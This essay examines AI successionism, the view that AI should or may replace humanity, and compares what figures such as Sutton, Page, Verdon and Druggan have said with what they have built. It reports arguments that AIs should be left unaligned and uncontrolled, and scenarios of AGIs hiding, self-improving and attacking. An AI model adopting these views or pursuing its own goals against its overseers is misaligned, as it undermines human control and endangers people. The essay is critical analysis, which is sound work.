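# The gap between saying AI should replace humanity and building an AI to do it

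## What is successionism, and what would count as acting on it?

Successionism, or AI successionism, is the view that artificial intelligence should replace humanity, or may acceptably do so, even if people die out. Some AI researchers, engineers and writers openly hold this view. In September 2025 a group of them met at the New York Academy of Sciences for a symposium on the "worthy successor", a phrase the organiser, AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, uses for an AI so valuable that it would be good for it to replace humanity. The journalist Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, three companies that build leading AI systems, also attended. She was let in on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name, because the attendees know how most people regard the idea.

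People close to AI development sometimes say that AI might rightly replace everyone. Whether any of them has tried to make that happen depends a good deal on what counts as trying.

### Aligned, unaligned and hostile AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary a little. The editors' introduction to an extract from a book by the biophysicist Gregory Stock, *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), describes an AI that reasons as well as humans and can learn skills beyond its initial training. Superintelligence, or ASI, means an AI far better than people at nearly everything.

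An aligned AI reliably pursues what its makers or users intend, without harm to people. An unaligned AI has aims that do not depend on human wishes or welfare, whether by accident or by choice. A company might train an AI to run its warehouses and, through an unnoticed flaw in the training, end up with a system that pursues something else. Or an engineer might decide that steering another mind is wrong and let the AI settle its own goals. The term "hostile AI" is narrower and covers only systems that somebody builds to displace or harm people.

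These terms do not rank AIs by danger, since an AI that went wrong by accident might kill as many people as one built to kill. But a hostile AI exists only if someone wants it, whereas an AI can go wrong by accident without anyone wanting that. An obedient AI used by a would-be mass murderer also counts as hostile, because alignment in the sense above rules out harm, even when the AI does what its user intends.

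### Machines that displace people, and people who become machines

Samuel defines AI successionists as people who think that AI is humanity's "rightful heir", the next step in cosmic evolution. They believe that because AIs could become our moral superiors, it is wrong to suppress them or even to align them with human values. In their view, humanity should bring about its successor and hand over the world, even if humans go extinct as a result.

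Faggella argued at the symposium that the capacity for experience may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is only its current carrier. If AI could carry it much further, and have experiences more valuable than people can imagine, he saw no reason for humanity to insist on keeping that role. The argument depends on AIs being conscious, which nobody has established. It also assumes that value can be added up without taking anyone's point of view. Samuel rejects this assumption, writing that value is always value to someone and that people are valuable to people.

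Her definition combines a claim about what AIs could become, a judgement that replacing humanity with them would be good, and a duty to bring that about. Many people called successionists hold only part of this, and some at the symposium did not call themselves successionists. Some were transhumanists, who want technology to improve the species through longer lives, sharper minds and eventually mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer), so that some version of humanity carries on. Others were posthumanists, who want humanity to produce descendants that leave it behind altogether.

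Émile Torres, a philosopher and a hostile critic of these movements, thinks the label does harm by covering too little. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates two routes to a world without people as they now are. On one, engineers build autonomous superintelligences from scratch, and these displace humanity "like an invasive species let loose on an island". On the other, the new beings are transformed versions of existing people, who have enhanced their bodies, merged with machines or moved into computers. Torres argues that many in Silicon Valley who reject the first route want the second, and that readers who hear only about successionism will miss them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the same fork in a 2017 blog post that The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) quotes. Humanity, he wrote, could be "the biological bootloader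 for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or it could work out "what a successful merge looks like". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do.)

Torres distinguishes people who want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans (the "coexistence view") from those who want posthumans to take over (the "replacement view"). Torres thinks the first view would lead to the second, because ordinary people would be useless to the new species and would use up resources it wanted. That forecast may be right, but someone who hopes to upload their own mind and would be horrified if everybody else died has not professed successionism, even if their view would lead to it.

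The two routes have opposite implications for who might build a dangerous AI. The people who want transformation, as Torres describes them, want an aligned superintelligence because they expect it to transform them, so they have a selfish reason to fear a hostile one. A person who is content for newly made machines to displace everyone has no such reason. The term "successionism" is best kept for this second view.

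### Handing over control to an AI that serves people

The essayist Scott Alexander complains of a different confusion, between "true successionism" and handoverism, in *Against Against Handover* (Astral Codex Ten, October 2026). In true successionism, AIs take over and kill people or override their interests. In handoverism, people put their own interests first but may find that aligned AIs in positions of control serve them best. He finds handoverism plausible, but calls true successionism a compact description of what AI safety is against.

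Alexander's proposals run from weak to strong. In the weakest, military AIs are loyal to democracy and not to any person or group, so no president could use them for a coup. He counts even this as a handover, though he thinks it differs little from relying on soldiers who believe in democracy, as we do now. In the next proposal, an AI runs for president. In the one after that, each citizen trains an AI on their own political views and sends it to negotiate with everyone else's. In the strongest, under the heading "God", people build a godlike AI, become convinced that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

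Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, finds this much closer to dystopia than its advocates do. She asks where most of humanity would give its consent, what democracy would mean in such a world, and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. The last question is awkward here because a handoverist who misjudged the AI could bring about the world that a successionist hopes for.

The two would still want different things, and asking what each would say if the AI turned out badly for people would reveal the difference. The handoverist would want the power back. The phrase "hand over the world" does not distinguish them, because Samuel's definition of successionism also uses it.

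### From predicting replacement to attempting it

Even within successionism proper, people commit themselves to very different degrees. The examples in this table are invented.

| Step | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Expecting AI to replace people, with no view on whether that is good | "In two hundred years the machines will run everything and there won't be any of us left." |
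| Accepting | Having no objection if it happens | "If that's how it goes, I can live with it." |
| Preferring | Judging it better than a future that people keep | "Better a galaxy of great minds than a galaxy of us." |
| Intending | Having decided to help bring it about | An engineer writes a plan for an AI that will take power from people, and starts saving for the computers. |
| Attempting | Having begun | The engineer rents the computers and trains the AI to that end. |

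People can take one of these steps without taking the next. Teslo talked to someone at a big AI lab who expected a superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently, but who told her this was not his preferred outcome. He was forecasting a handover, not extinction, but he too was predicting something he didn't wish for. A researcher from a major AI company went as far as acceptance. Over drinks after the New York symposium, he told Samuel that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." A biologist at the same table was more enthusiastic. He wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people, and then to "take it off the leash" so that it would direct its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group to come through. He had a preference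 and a proposal about what everyone should do, but nothing in the Vox article suggests that he meant to do any of it himself.

Other statements are harder to place. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many people took this to mean that AI should replace humanity, and quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought it showed a man "ready to replace humans with machines". Teslo read it more mildly and thought Musk seemed to have made peace with the possibility. Marcus's reading puts Musk at preferring replacement or beyond, while Teslo's puts him at accepting it. In the post, Musk calls the spread of superintelligence a success but doesn't say whether any people would still be around to see it.

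Two features of the ladder affect what evidence we can hope to find. First, people publish the opinions that make up the lower steps, but someone who had reached the fourth would have strong reason to keep quiet about it, and only the fifth leaves traces such as code and rented machines. Second, a person can reach the top without passing through the middle. Somebody might set out to build a hostile AI out of hatred or despair, or as a joke, with no opinion about the moral worth of machines.

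### Four kinds of conduct

What people do needs sorting as well as what they think. The possibilities fall into four kinds:

- (a) building an AI meant to harm or displace people;
- (b) building an AI with its own aims and deliberately leaving it uncontrolled;
- (c) speeding AI up, or opposing safety measures, because one favours replacement;
- (d) talk alone.

In kind (a), the builder aims to displace people, so the AI is hostile by definition. In kind (b), the builder chooses to leave the AI unaligned, knowing that it might displace people, but may sincerely hope that it will be kind to them. Criminal law draws roughly the same distinction between killing on purpose and killing through recklessness. A successionist who thinks it wrong to align AIs with human values has a direct argument for (b), and need not wish anybody harm. Somebody who released an uncontrolled AI because they fully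 expected it to displace people would have crossed into (a). A company that ships a product with weak controls because it is in a hurry has done neither. Its carelessness may be just as deadly, but it isn't evidence of what the company's engineers believe.

It is hard to tell whether someone's actions fall under (c) because that depends on their motive. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement begun in 2022 that wants to speed up AI development and opposes most restraints on it. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Samuel takes the movement to favour speed even at humanity's expense. Yet people also want faster AI for profit, for new medicines or to keep ahead of a rival country, and a person can put "e/acc" in a social media profile for any of those reasons. To count someone's lobbying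 or engineering under (c), we would need reason to think that they would have acted differently without the wish for replacement. Outsiders rarely have such evidence, so (c) is likely to be both the most common way of acting on successionism and the hardest to demonstrate.

Kind (d) covers speeches, essays, posts and casual remarks. Each expresses a professed view, meaning what a person says they believe, whether or not it guides what they do. Much successionist speech is what economists call cheap talk, a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make, that nobody can check and that binds nobody. Saying "I'm okay with it," for example, doesn't commit the speaker to doing anything. Talk can still have effects if it persuades a listener to build something or block a safety rule. The listener has then done (a), (b) or (c), but the speaker has still only done (d).

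### Why it matters whether willing builders exist

At present, few people have the skill and money to build the most capable AI. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the guest argued that this makes their personal beliefs "load-bearing" for decisions that may affect a whole civilisation. If building such AI becomes cheap, the beliefs of a much larger and less visible group will matter.

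A familiar argument among AI safety researchers is that if AGI becomes cheap enough for thousands of groups to build, or if one is released as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, somebody will build or run one unsafely. If a single unsafe AGI could do irreparable damage, then whoever has aligned AI first must use it to stop the rest. Researchers call this a pivotal act, a single intervention that prevents anybody else from building a dangerous AGI.

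Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes a version in which the technical problem of alignment has been solved. He expects the first AGIs will probably follow their owners' orders, because people who run AGI projects like power and because obedience seems easier to build in than good values. If nobody carries out a pivotal act, such AGIs will spread. Each can improve itself, so an owner can order one to hide, become more capable and then attack. The result resembles a many-player prisoner's dilemma with a single round, since every owner gains by attacking first and there is no later round in which to punish an attacker. Herd adds that decent people will hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst owner tends to attack first.

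Herd lists objections himself. A small number of owners with similar values might act together. Nuclear powers have so far held off from attacking each other, though there are only nine of them. A coalition of AGIs might watch for dangerous projects, perhaps without ending privacy. A commenter on the post argues that if the first attack wins, a pivotal act must be feasible by the same means, so the good owners can go first. Herd replies that the act might be feasible but still bloody, which is why they would put it off. Eli Tyre, whom Herd quotes, says a pivotal act is needed only if weapons favour the attacker or the more intelligent side and can be developed and used cheaply or quietly. If defence turned out to be easy, much of the argument would fail.

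The argument holds even without successionists, since careless builders are enough, and Herd's own villain is a would-be ruler who wants an obedient AI and a world left to enjoy. Still, its strength depends partly on who the unsafe builders are. One can give careless builders better tools or deter them with the law. A would-be ruler has something to lose, so the threat of retaliation might work as it has on nine nuclear states. None of these works on a builder who regards human extinction as acceptable. If such people exist and would act, the case for universal surveillance or a pre-emptive strike is much stronger, and so is the case for letting aligned AIs do the policing, which is itself a form of handover. If there are hardly any, those measures have to be justified by the risks from careless or ambitious builders, and milder measures might be enough for those.

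Under Herd's post, the same commenter who worries about irreversible value alignment reports having talked to people in that field who would "bite that bullet" and replace humanity with more efficient, happier AI minds. The report is second-hand and doesn't name them. Taken at face value, it means that they prefer replacement and that their conduct falls under (d), whereas the argument from cheap AGI depends on there being people who would do (a) or (b) once they could afford to. Estimating how many such people there are from how many express the preference requires a base rate, which here is how often people who say such things go on to do them.

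## What have known successionists said, and what have they done?

Seven people have left enough public evidence of both their successionist views and their work to compare the two. They are the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Google co-founder Larry Page, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, the market researcher Daniel Faggella, and Michael Druggan, an engineer who lost his job at Elon Musk's company xAI in 2025.

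Most of their statements reached the public through journalists and critics who went looking for them. David Price collected several in a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay on what he calls the "cheerful apocalyptics", which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts at length. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises the same essay and includes a remark by Faggella. Torres made an earlier collection in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* (2024). Garrison Lovely interviewed Sutton for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), and Sutton explained his views more fully to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* covers a speech he gave in Edmonton the same year. Druggan's story comes from Tech Issues Today, a small technology site.

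The letters in the table stand for the four kinds of conduct: (a) building a hostile AI, (b) deliberately leaving an AI uncontrolled, (c) speeding up AI or fighting safety measures out of a wish for AI to replace humanity, and (d) only talking.

| Person | Statement | Work | Safety and limits on AI | Kind | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Sutton | 2015: asks whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone. 2023: people "should not resist succession" | AI research at DeepMind, then Keen Technologies, now his own start-up, Oak Lab | Opposes pauses, limits on computing power and aligning AI to people's goals. Wants change to be voluntary | (d), and (c) in his campaigning | Lovely, Patel, BetaKit |
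| Larry Page | 2015, as others recall it: digital life is a "desirable next step" in evolution | Co-founded Google, which owns DeepMind | Reportedly called attempts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist" | (d) | Lovely, Landymore, Vox |
| Guillaume Verdon | 2022: the consciousness worth preserving need not be human | Founded e/acc and a company that designs efficient computers | Wants superintelligent machines as soon as possible | (c), if we take him at his word | Truthdig, Vox |
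| Daniel Faggella | 2025: AI may carry consciousness further than people can | Market research on AI. Organised the New York symposium | Gave a critic of his view a place on the programme | (d) | Vox, Landymore |
| Hans Moravec | 1989: humanity is in its last century, and he will suggest how to "help the process along" | Robotics research at Carnegie Mellon University | Torres quotes him on neither | (d) | Truthdig |
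| Jürgen Schmidhuber | By 2024: humans "will not remain the crown of creation", and that is all right | Directs an AI research institute in Switzerland | Torres quotes him on neither | (d) | Truthdig |
| Michael Druggan | 2025: it would be selfish to prevent a vastly more valuable AI | Engineer at xAI until it dismissed him | Says he doesn't want extinction, but that superintelligence is "worth the risk" | (d) | Tech Issues Today |

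On these accounts, none of the seven has tried to build a hostile AI, or released an AI with its own aims and left it uncontrolled. This is limited evidence about what other successionists would do. If the seven were a random sample, and a share *p* of all successionists would make such an attempt, the chance of finding no attempt among the seven would be (1 − *p*)⁷, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 35%. So their record could not rule out that a quarter of successionists would try. The sample also isn't random, and most of the seven could never have paid for a serious attempt.

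### Larry Page, at second hand

Page, whose fortune Lovely put at about $120 billion in early 2024, could have paid for such an AI. His views are the least directly documented of anyone's on the list. The main source is *Life 3.0*, a book by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, who recalls Page arguing at a birthday party for Musk that digital life is the natural next step in "cosmic evolution". When Musk disagreed, Page reportedly accused him of speciesism, meaning a prejudice against minds made of silicon. Landymore and Samuel in Vox date the argument to 2015, while the Slashdot summary gives 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out.

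All of this comes from other people's recollections of an argument at a party, and the retellings leave out part of Page's case. Torres, in Truthdig, quotes that part, in which Page expected that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome was "almost certain to be good". This is a forecast about how freed AIs would behave, and we can't tell from it what he would want if they turned on people.

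Torres stresses that Google owns DeepMind, which says it aims to build superintelligence, but a search company has plenty of commercial reasons to own an AI laboratory. If Page's opinion had guided Google, we would expect the company to have built an AI and deliberately left it to choose its own goals. Instead Google, like its rivals, tries to sell AI that does what its users ask.

Moravec's 1989 article has the most alarming sentence in the table, an offer to help bring on the end of the human race. He also calls himself an author who "cheerfully concludes" that the end is near, and the tone suggests a provocation more than a plan. Schmidhuber says that people are a small part of a universe moving towards greater complexity, and he finds beauty in that. He accepts replacement in the long run but doesn't ask anyone to do anything about it.

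### Richard Sutton, who argues and builds

Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. He has been talking about succession for at least ten years, and his remarks have become more explicit. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said there was nothing sacred about human DNA. If people really were holding the universe back, he added, "I think it would be OK."

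Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession, whether to AIs or to AI-enhanced people, is inevitable. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so there is no agreement on how to run the world. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They will go on past the human level to superintelligence. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He thinks we should be proud of succession, since he counts the arrival of designed minds among the great stages of the universe, along with the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life.

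Patel accepted all four steps and still objected. He pointed out that future humans might turn out to be Nazis, and that we wouldn't feel comfortable handing them power just because they were our kin. This is a good objection because the argument, if it works, shows only that succession will happen. Whether to welcome it depends on what the successors are like, and Sutton himself allows that some versions would be bad. The first step also describes only how people run the world now, and Sutton campaigns to keep the world that way by opposing central control of AI. If governments agreed on a limit on AI and enforced it, the first step would be false and the conclusion would no longer follow.

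He does set conditions. He told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which on a plain reading rules out building an AI to attack anyone. In a 2023 talk at the University of Toronto, described in Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, and that it would be unethical to keep powerful ones as slaves, though he exempted systems such as self-driving cars. He asked Price whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing.

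This amounts to a moral argument for conduct (b), at least for some future machines. It is hard to reconcile with the wish for voluntary change. Once powerful AIs set their own goals, people's consent matters only if the AIs choose to care about it. A child who grew up to be thousands of times more capable than everyone else would worry most parents.

In 2022 Sutton and two colleagues published the Alberta Plan, a research programme for machines that learn constantly, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. DeepMind closed its Edmonton laboratory in 2023, and Sutton then left its parent company, Alphabet, helped to found the Openmind Research Institute and joined Keen Technologies, a start-up run by the games programmer John Carmack. When Amii, the Alberta institute that Sutton advises, announced the partnership with Keen, it gave the goal as AGI and listed Keen's backers, who had put in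 $20 million and included the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sutton has since left Keen to found Oak Lab in Toronto with a colleague, Khurram Javed. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, they want to build an agent that learns continuously from its surroundings, builds its own model of the world and evaluates its own attempts. They want it eventually to run on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

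An agent that keeps learning after its release is harder to vet than a fixed one, because its later behaviour depends on experiences that nobody could test in advance. That is a safety problem, but a maker of warehouse robots would want the same ability for ordinary reasons. There is no statement in the announcement that Oak Lab means to leave its agents uncontrolled. Sutton's methods are also older than his public talk of succession. Patel notes in the interview that researchers have had many of the techniques since the 1990s. Sutton would probably be doing much the same research if he had never thought about succession. He told the Edmonton audience that philosophy was a hobby and that he spent his days "in the scientific trenches" writing algorithms, and his career supports that description.

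### Guillaume Verdon, who says his work serves the belief

Verdon comes closest to claiming that he is acting on the view. In December 2022 somebody asked him on X whether the consciousness that e/acc wants to preserve could be non-human. He agreed, and wrote that he was "personally working on transducing the light of consciousness to inorganic matter". In a podcast the next year, which Torres quotes in Truthdig, he said that people naturally favour their own family, then their nation, then "team human". But he said that humans are badly adapted to living on other planets, so some other form of life would go to the stars.

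His company aims to make the world's most efficient computers. According to Vox, its investors include Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and Balaji Srinivasan, who promotes new territories that companies would build and govern.

The 2022 post would be the evidence of motive that conduct (c) usually lacks if Verdon meant it literally, but there are reasons to doubt that he did. He wrote it as "Beff Jezos", a comic persona, in a movement that relies on jokes and slogans, and he names no product in the words Torres quotes. Cheap, efficient computing would also make money whether or not anyone believes that chips can be conscious, and an investor can back the company without sharing its founder's hopes. Tan, for example, has posted that e/acc is "not 'replace humans with robots'", and that more technology would mean more humans as well as more AIs.

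Verdon is building an efficient computer, which could run a hostile AI, a medical program or a test that detects hostile AIs. So even if he meant everything he said, the computer would speed up AI in general and could not by itself displace anyone.

### Michael Druggan, who lost his job

Druggan was an engineer at xAI and, by his own description, part of the "worthy successor" movement. He wrote that if a future AI could have 10¹⁰⁰ times the moral significance of a human, it would be "extremely selfish" of him to prevent its existence, even if it threatened the people he loved most. When another X user said they would prefer their child to live, he answered, "Selfish tbh", in a post he later deleted. He then announced that xAI had dismissed him over his posts about AI philosophy.

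The AI in Druggan's example would outweigh all of the world's roughly 8 billion people by a factor of more than 10⁹⁰. If we multiply value by probability, even one chance in 10⁸⁰ of creating such a being would be worth 10²⁰ human lives. Somebody who acted on this arithmetic would have no obvious reason to stop at posting about it. Tech Issues Today reports only that Druggan posted about it. After his dismissal he said that he was not "anti-human" and did not want extinction.

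The claim that xAI dismissed Druggan for his indifference to human survival rests on his own account, and the article quotes nobody from xAI about it. Earlier that year, xAI had threatened to dismiss another engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, unless he deleted a post ranking its unreleased model, Grok 3, against competitors, and he resigned. A lawsuit, if its claims are true, makes it harder still to see Druggan's dismissal as xAI taking a stand for humanity. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers the suit by Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025 after he complained repeatedly that it was neglecting safety.

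Druggan lost a job because of his posts. The loss would be evidence of how firmly he held the view only if he had expected it, and it is unclear whether he did.

### Daniel Faggella and the New York symposium

Faggella leads the movement Druggan named, and its New York symposium is the best view outsiders have had of it. Attendance was by invitation, and Samuel reports in Vox that the guests included staff from the AI companies and people from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued in his talk that AI should remain a tool for people. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. The audience loudly applauded Faggella's talk.

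We should be careful about reading much into attendance, since Carson and Samuel were there too. A bigger problem is that Samuel was allowed to name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't identify the lab staff, whose work matters most for the question. The researcher who told her he was "okay" with human extinction might spend his days making models more powerful, or just as easily writing safety tests. Without his name, we can't compare his words with his work.

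Faggella is not reported to have done anything beyond organising and speaking. He told Price, in cruder words, that moral value would not rest forever with creatures that have opposable thumbs. David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, interprets him as believing that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. But Faggella's successor must be "worthy", so someone who shares his view has grounds to oppose a careless project that might replace humanity with something that has no experiences.

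### Opposing limits on AI

If successionists act on their opinions at all, they most likely do so in arguments over safety rules. Sutton's Edmonton speech is the fullest example. He described letters calling for a pause in AI development, attempts to align AI with people's goals, limits on computing power, and "safety" itself as calls for "centralized control". He compared them to controls on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions, and said that fear drives the arguments for all of them. He wants "decentralized cooperation" instead, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. He admitted that humans are often bad at this.

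He had already told BetaKit that people who warn of AI catastrophe were "out of line". In a speech that September, reported in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said that organisations and people who benefit from the fear were stoking it. That may be true of some of them, but people who build AI with investors' money benefit when others are not afraid, so his point does little to show whether the fear is justified.

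A deeper problem with Sutton's case for cooperation comes from the fourth step of his own argument, that the most intelligent beings will end up with the resources and the power. Tariffs and sanctions work between parties that need something from each other. If Sutton is right about the fourth step, people will have little to offer these beings and no means of enforcing a bargain. At the Toronto talk, the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that history holds virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. Yet, as Lovely notes, humans have driven hundreds of other species to extinction, mostly without intending to. A species can die out because humans wanted its land, even if nobody hunted it.

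Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, told Lovely that Sutton and Page were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this "should be criminalized". When Lovely asked what exactly he wanted to outlaw, Bengio named attempts to create AIs that are strong enough to overpower people and have "their own self-interest by design".

Bengio's proposed rule would not punish opinions, so Sutton could still give speeches, Faggella could hold another symposium and e/acc could publish whatever it liked. The offence would cover conduct (b), and conduct (a) where the hostile AI had interests of its own. It would not cover an obedient AI used by a murderer, or an AI that went wrong by accident, since nobody would have designed its self-interest. Agents that learn from rewards would be a harder case, because they arguably have an interest in their rewards, and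 a prosecutor might call that self-interest by design. However, no agent that Oak Lab has announced could overpower anyone, so none would meet the rule's other condition.

E/acc's opposition to rules is looser and louder. Lovely describes e/acc as a mostly online network that formed in reaction to people who wanted to slow AI down. Many of those people came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and e/acc took its name from that movement's. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is one of e/acc's best-known supporters. In his October 2023 manifesto, he listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress, and called preventing AI that would have saved lives a form of murder.

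In one issue of its newsletter, the e/acc movement answered the question "Do you want to get rid of humans?" with a no, because "we love humans". In another, it said that e/acc "isn't human-centric" and that any flourishing consciousness was good. Torres suspects in Truthdig that the kinder message is marketing. That's possible, but anyone can join the movement by changing a line in their profile, so it will also include people who disagree with each other.

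Samuel thinks successionism is gaining political power. She writes in Vox that several technology leaders who have embraced it want to escape democratic control, through space colonies or company-built cities, and have won over the Trump administration. Their influence is easy to believe, but it is much less clear that successionism drives it. A person may want his own city because he dislikes taxes and regulators, without wanting machines to replace him. Andreessen, whom she names, has written that the machines "work for us".

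In the podcast interview that Qureshi summarises, the guest says that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and that the high-status move is to build something disruptive. If so, a movement that mocks caution could also weaken safety work by making engineers embarrassed to raise concerns, even if it blocked no laws. It would be very difficult to say how much of any such embarrassment e/acc caused.

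### Would people who only want money do the same?

Conduct (c) is evidence of successionism only if successionists act differently from other people, and much of the time they don't. Andreessen fights AI rules as hard as anyone while insisting that AI is good for people. Start-ups use the language of replacement to attract attention. Mechanize, one of the companies the podcast guest mentions, advertises that it will "automate and replace all human labour", which is a promise to employers and not a position on whether AI should replace humanity.

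A stated fear of AI doesn't predict restraint either. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and said the same year that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". He also told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me". Musk took humanity's side in the argument with Page, but his company now competes with Google to build the most capable AI. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk would want to be there to see it even if it did turn out badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky has done more than anyone to spread the idea that AGI could kill everybody, yet Altman credited him in 2023 with having done "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly because he helped DeepMind find early funding.

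Opposing a pause in AI development is weak evidence that a founder is a successionist, because founders who care only about profit may oppose one too. Suppose that 90 out of 100 successionist founders would oppose a pause, and so would 80 out of 100 profit-driven founders. Learning that a founder opposes a pause would then raise the odds that he is a successionist rather than profit-driven by a factor of only 90/80, or 1.125. Behaviour that commercial motives discourage would be stronger evidence.

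Opposition to alignment itself is the best candidate for a sign that a founder is a successionist. A company that sells AI has reason to fight a pause, a cap on computing power or an expensive safety test, but no reason to object to obedience, because customers want products that do what they ask. If 30 in 100 successionist founders said it is wrong in principle to make AI serve human wishes, and 1 in 100 other founders did, then hearing a founder say so would multiply the odds that the founder is a successionist by 30.

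Sutton clearly passes this test. He objects both to aligning AI with people's goals and to the means of enforcing that alignment, and his reasons are the ones a successionist would give. Page passes too, if others have remembered him correctly. Apart from Verdon's claim about his own motives, most of e/acc's campaigning does not pass, because someone who wanted only profitable AI and light regulation would write the same posts.

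Even the better test identifies opinions more than actions. A successionist who acted on the view would have to give something up for it, for instance by shipping an AI that refused to obey paying customers because it had plans of its own. None of the companies here has done that, and their investors would presumably object if one did.

### Who is missing from the list

The seven are on the list because people who were collecting statements quoted them. Extinction Bounties, an advocacy project that designs legal deterrents against dangerous technology, has an archive called *Modern Proponents of Anti-Humanity Thought*. It is meant to convince doubters that some people really want humanity to go extinct, and it invites readers to send in more examples. One entry is the biologist Michael Levin, who wrote that if "highly intelligent, motivated, creative agents" supplanted him and humanity, he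 could hope for no better outcome. Collectors like these could add many more names without finding any new actions, because they aren't looking for them.

A list built from quotations also leaves out anyone who keeps quiet. That includes successionists with cautious employers, and it would include anyone with an actual plan. The list favours well-known researchers, who have laboratories and reputations to protect and would lose more by acting recklessly than an unknown programmer with the same opinions. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how the programmer would behave.

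The list's definition also excludes people who want humans to merge with machines, since they hope to survive in some form, though Torres would say that their project also ends with humanity replaced. People who have changed their minds are excluded too. Shapiro opens his essay on human replacement with "I used to believe this", and now argues against it while granting that the case is compelling. If many people drop the view after a few years, a count of old quotations would overstate how many will ever be in a position to act on it.

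Some successionists' views are known only secondhand. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, told Price that successionist talk was common at dinners and parties among AI researchers. He heard it argued that people with children become too committed to the human species, as though infected by a "mind virus", when they ought to get out of the way. He thinks that few people believe this but that those who do hold very influential positions. His estimate of their number is based on conversations he happened to hear.

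## How many people hold the view, and how far can their answers be trusted?

Nobody seems to have measured how many people think it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The largest surveys of AI researchers cover how likely they think a catastrophe is, or what worries them about AI. The percentages writers give for support for successionism come from one researcher's conversations with his colleagues. Even people who argue that the view is spreading cite no poll. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), such ideas "have gradually gained momentum", but its source is Samuel's Vox article, which is journalism and not a survey.

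### Surveys of likelihood and worry

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. It asked them how likely they thought it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Random groups got a general version of the question, one about people failing to control advanced AI, or one with a limit of a hundred years. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The share of respondents who gave more than a 10% chance ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

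These estimates don't show whether the respondents would mind the outcome. A frightened researcher and an enthusiastic successionist who both put the chance at 30% would give the same answer. Another question asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence (AI that outperforms people at every task) would be "for humans", and gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. A successionist could agree that extinction is extremely bad for humans and still think it good for the universe, but had no way to say so in their answer.

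Critics usually say the AI Impacts survey makes people look too worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its extinction question. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. That is a good defence of the median, but whichever side is right, the question measures what people expect to happen, not what they want.

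A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use, the most common worry. She concludes that most researchers worry about how people use AI today. Most of the other 96.6% probably think extinction is unlikely or something else is more urgent, so their answers don't show that they would accept it. A successionist might have written that nothing worried them (1.4% did) or that progress might stall (1.0%), but so might an engineer who simply likes AI.

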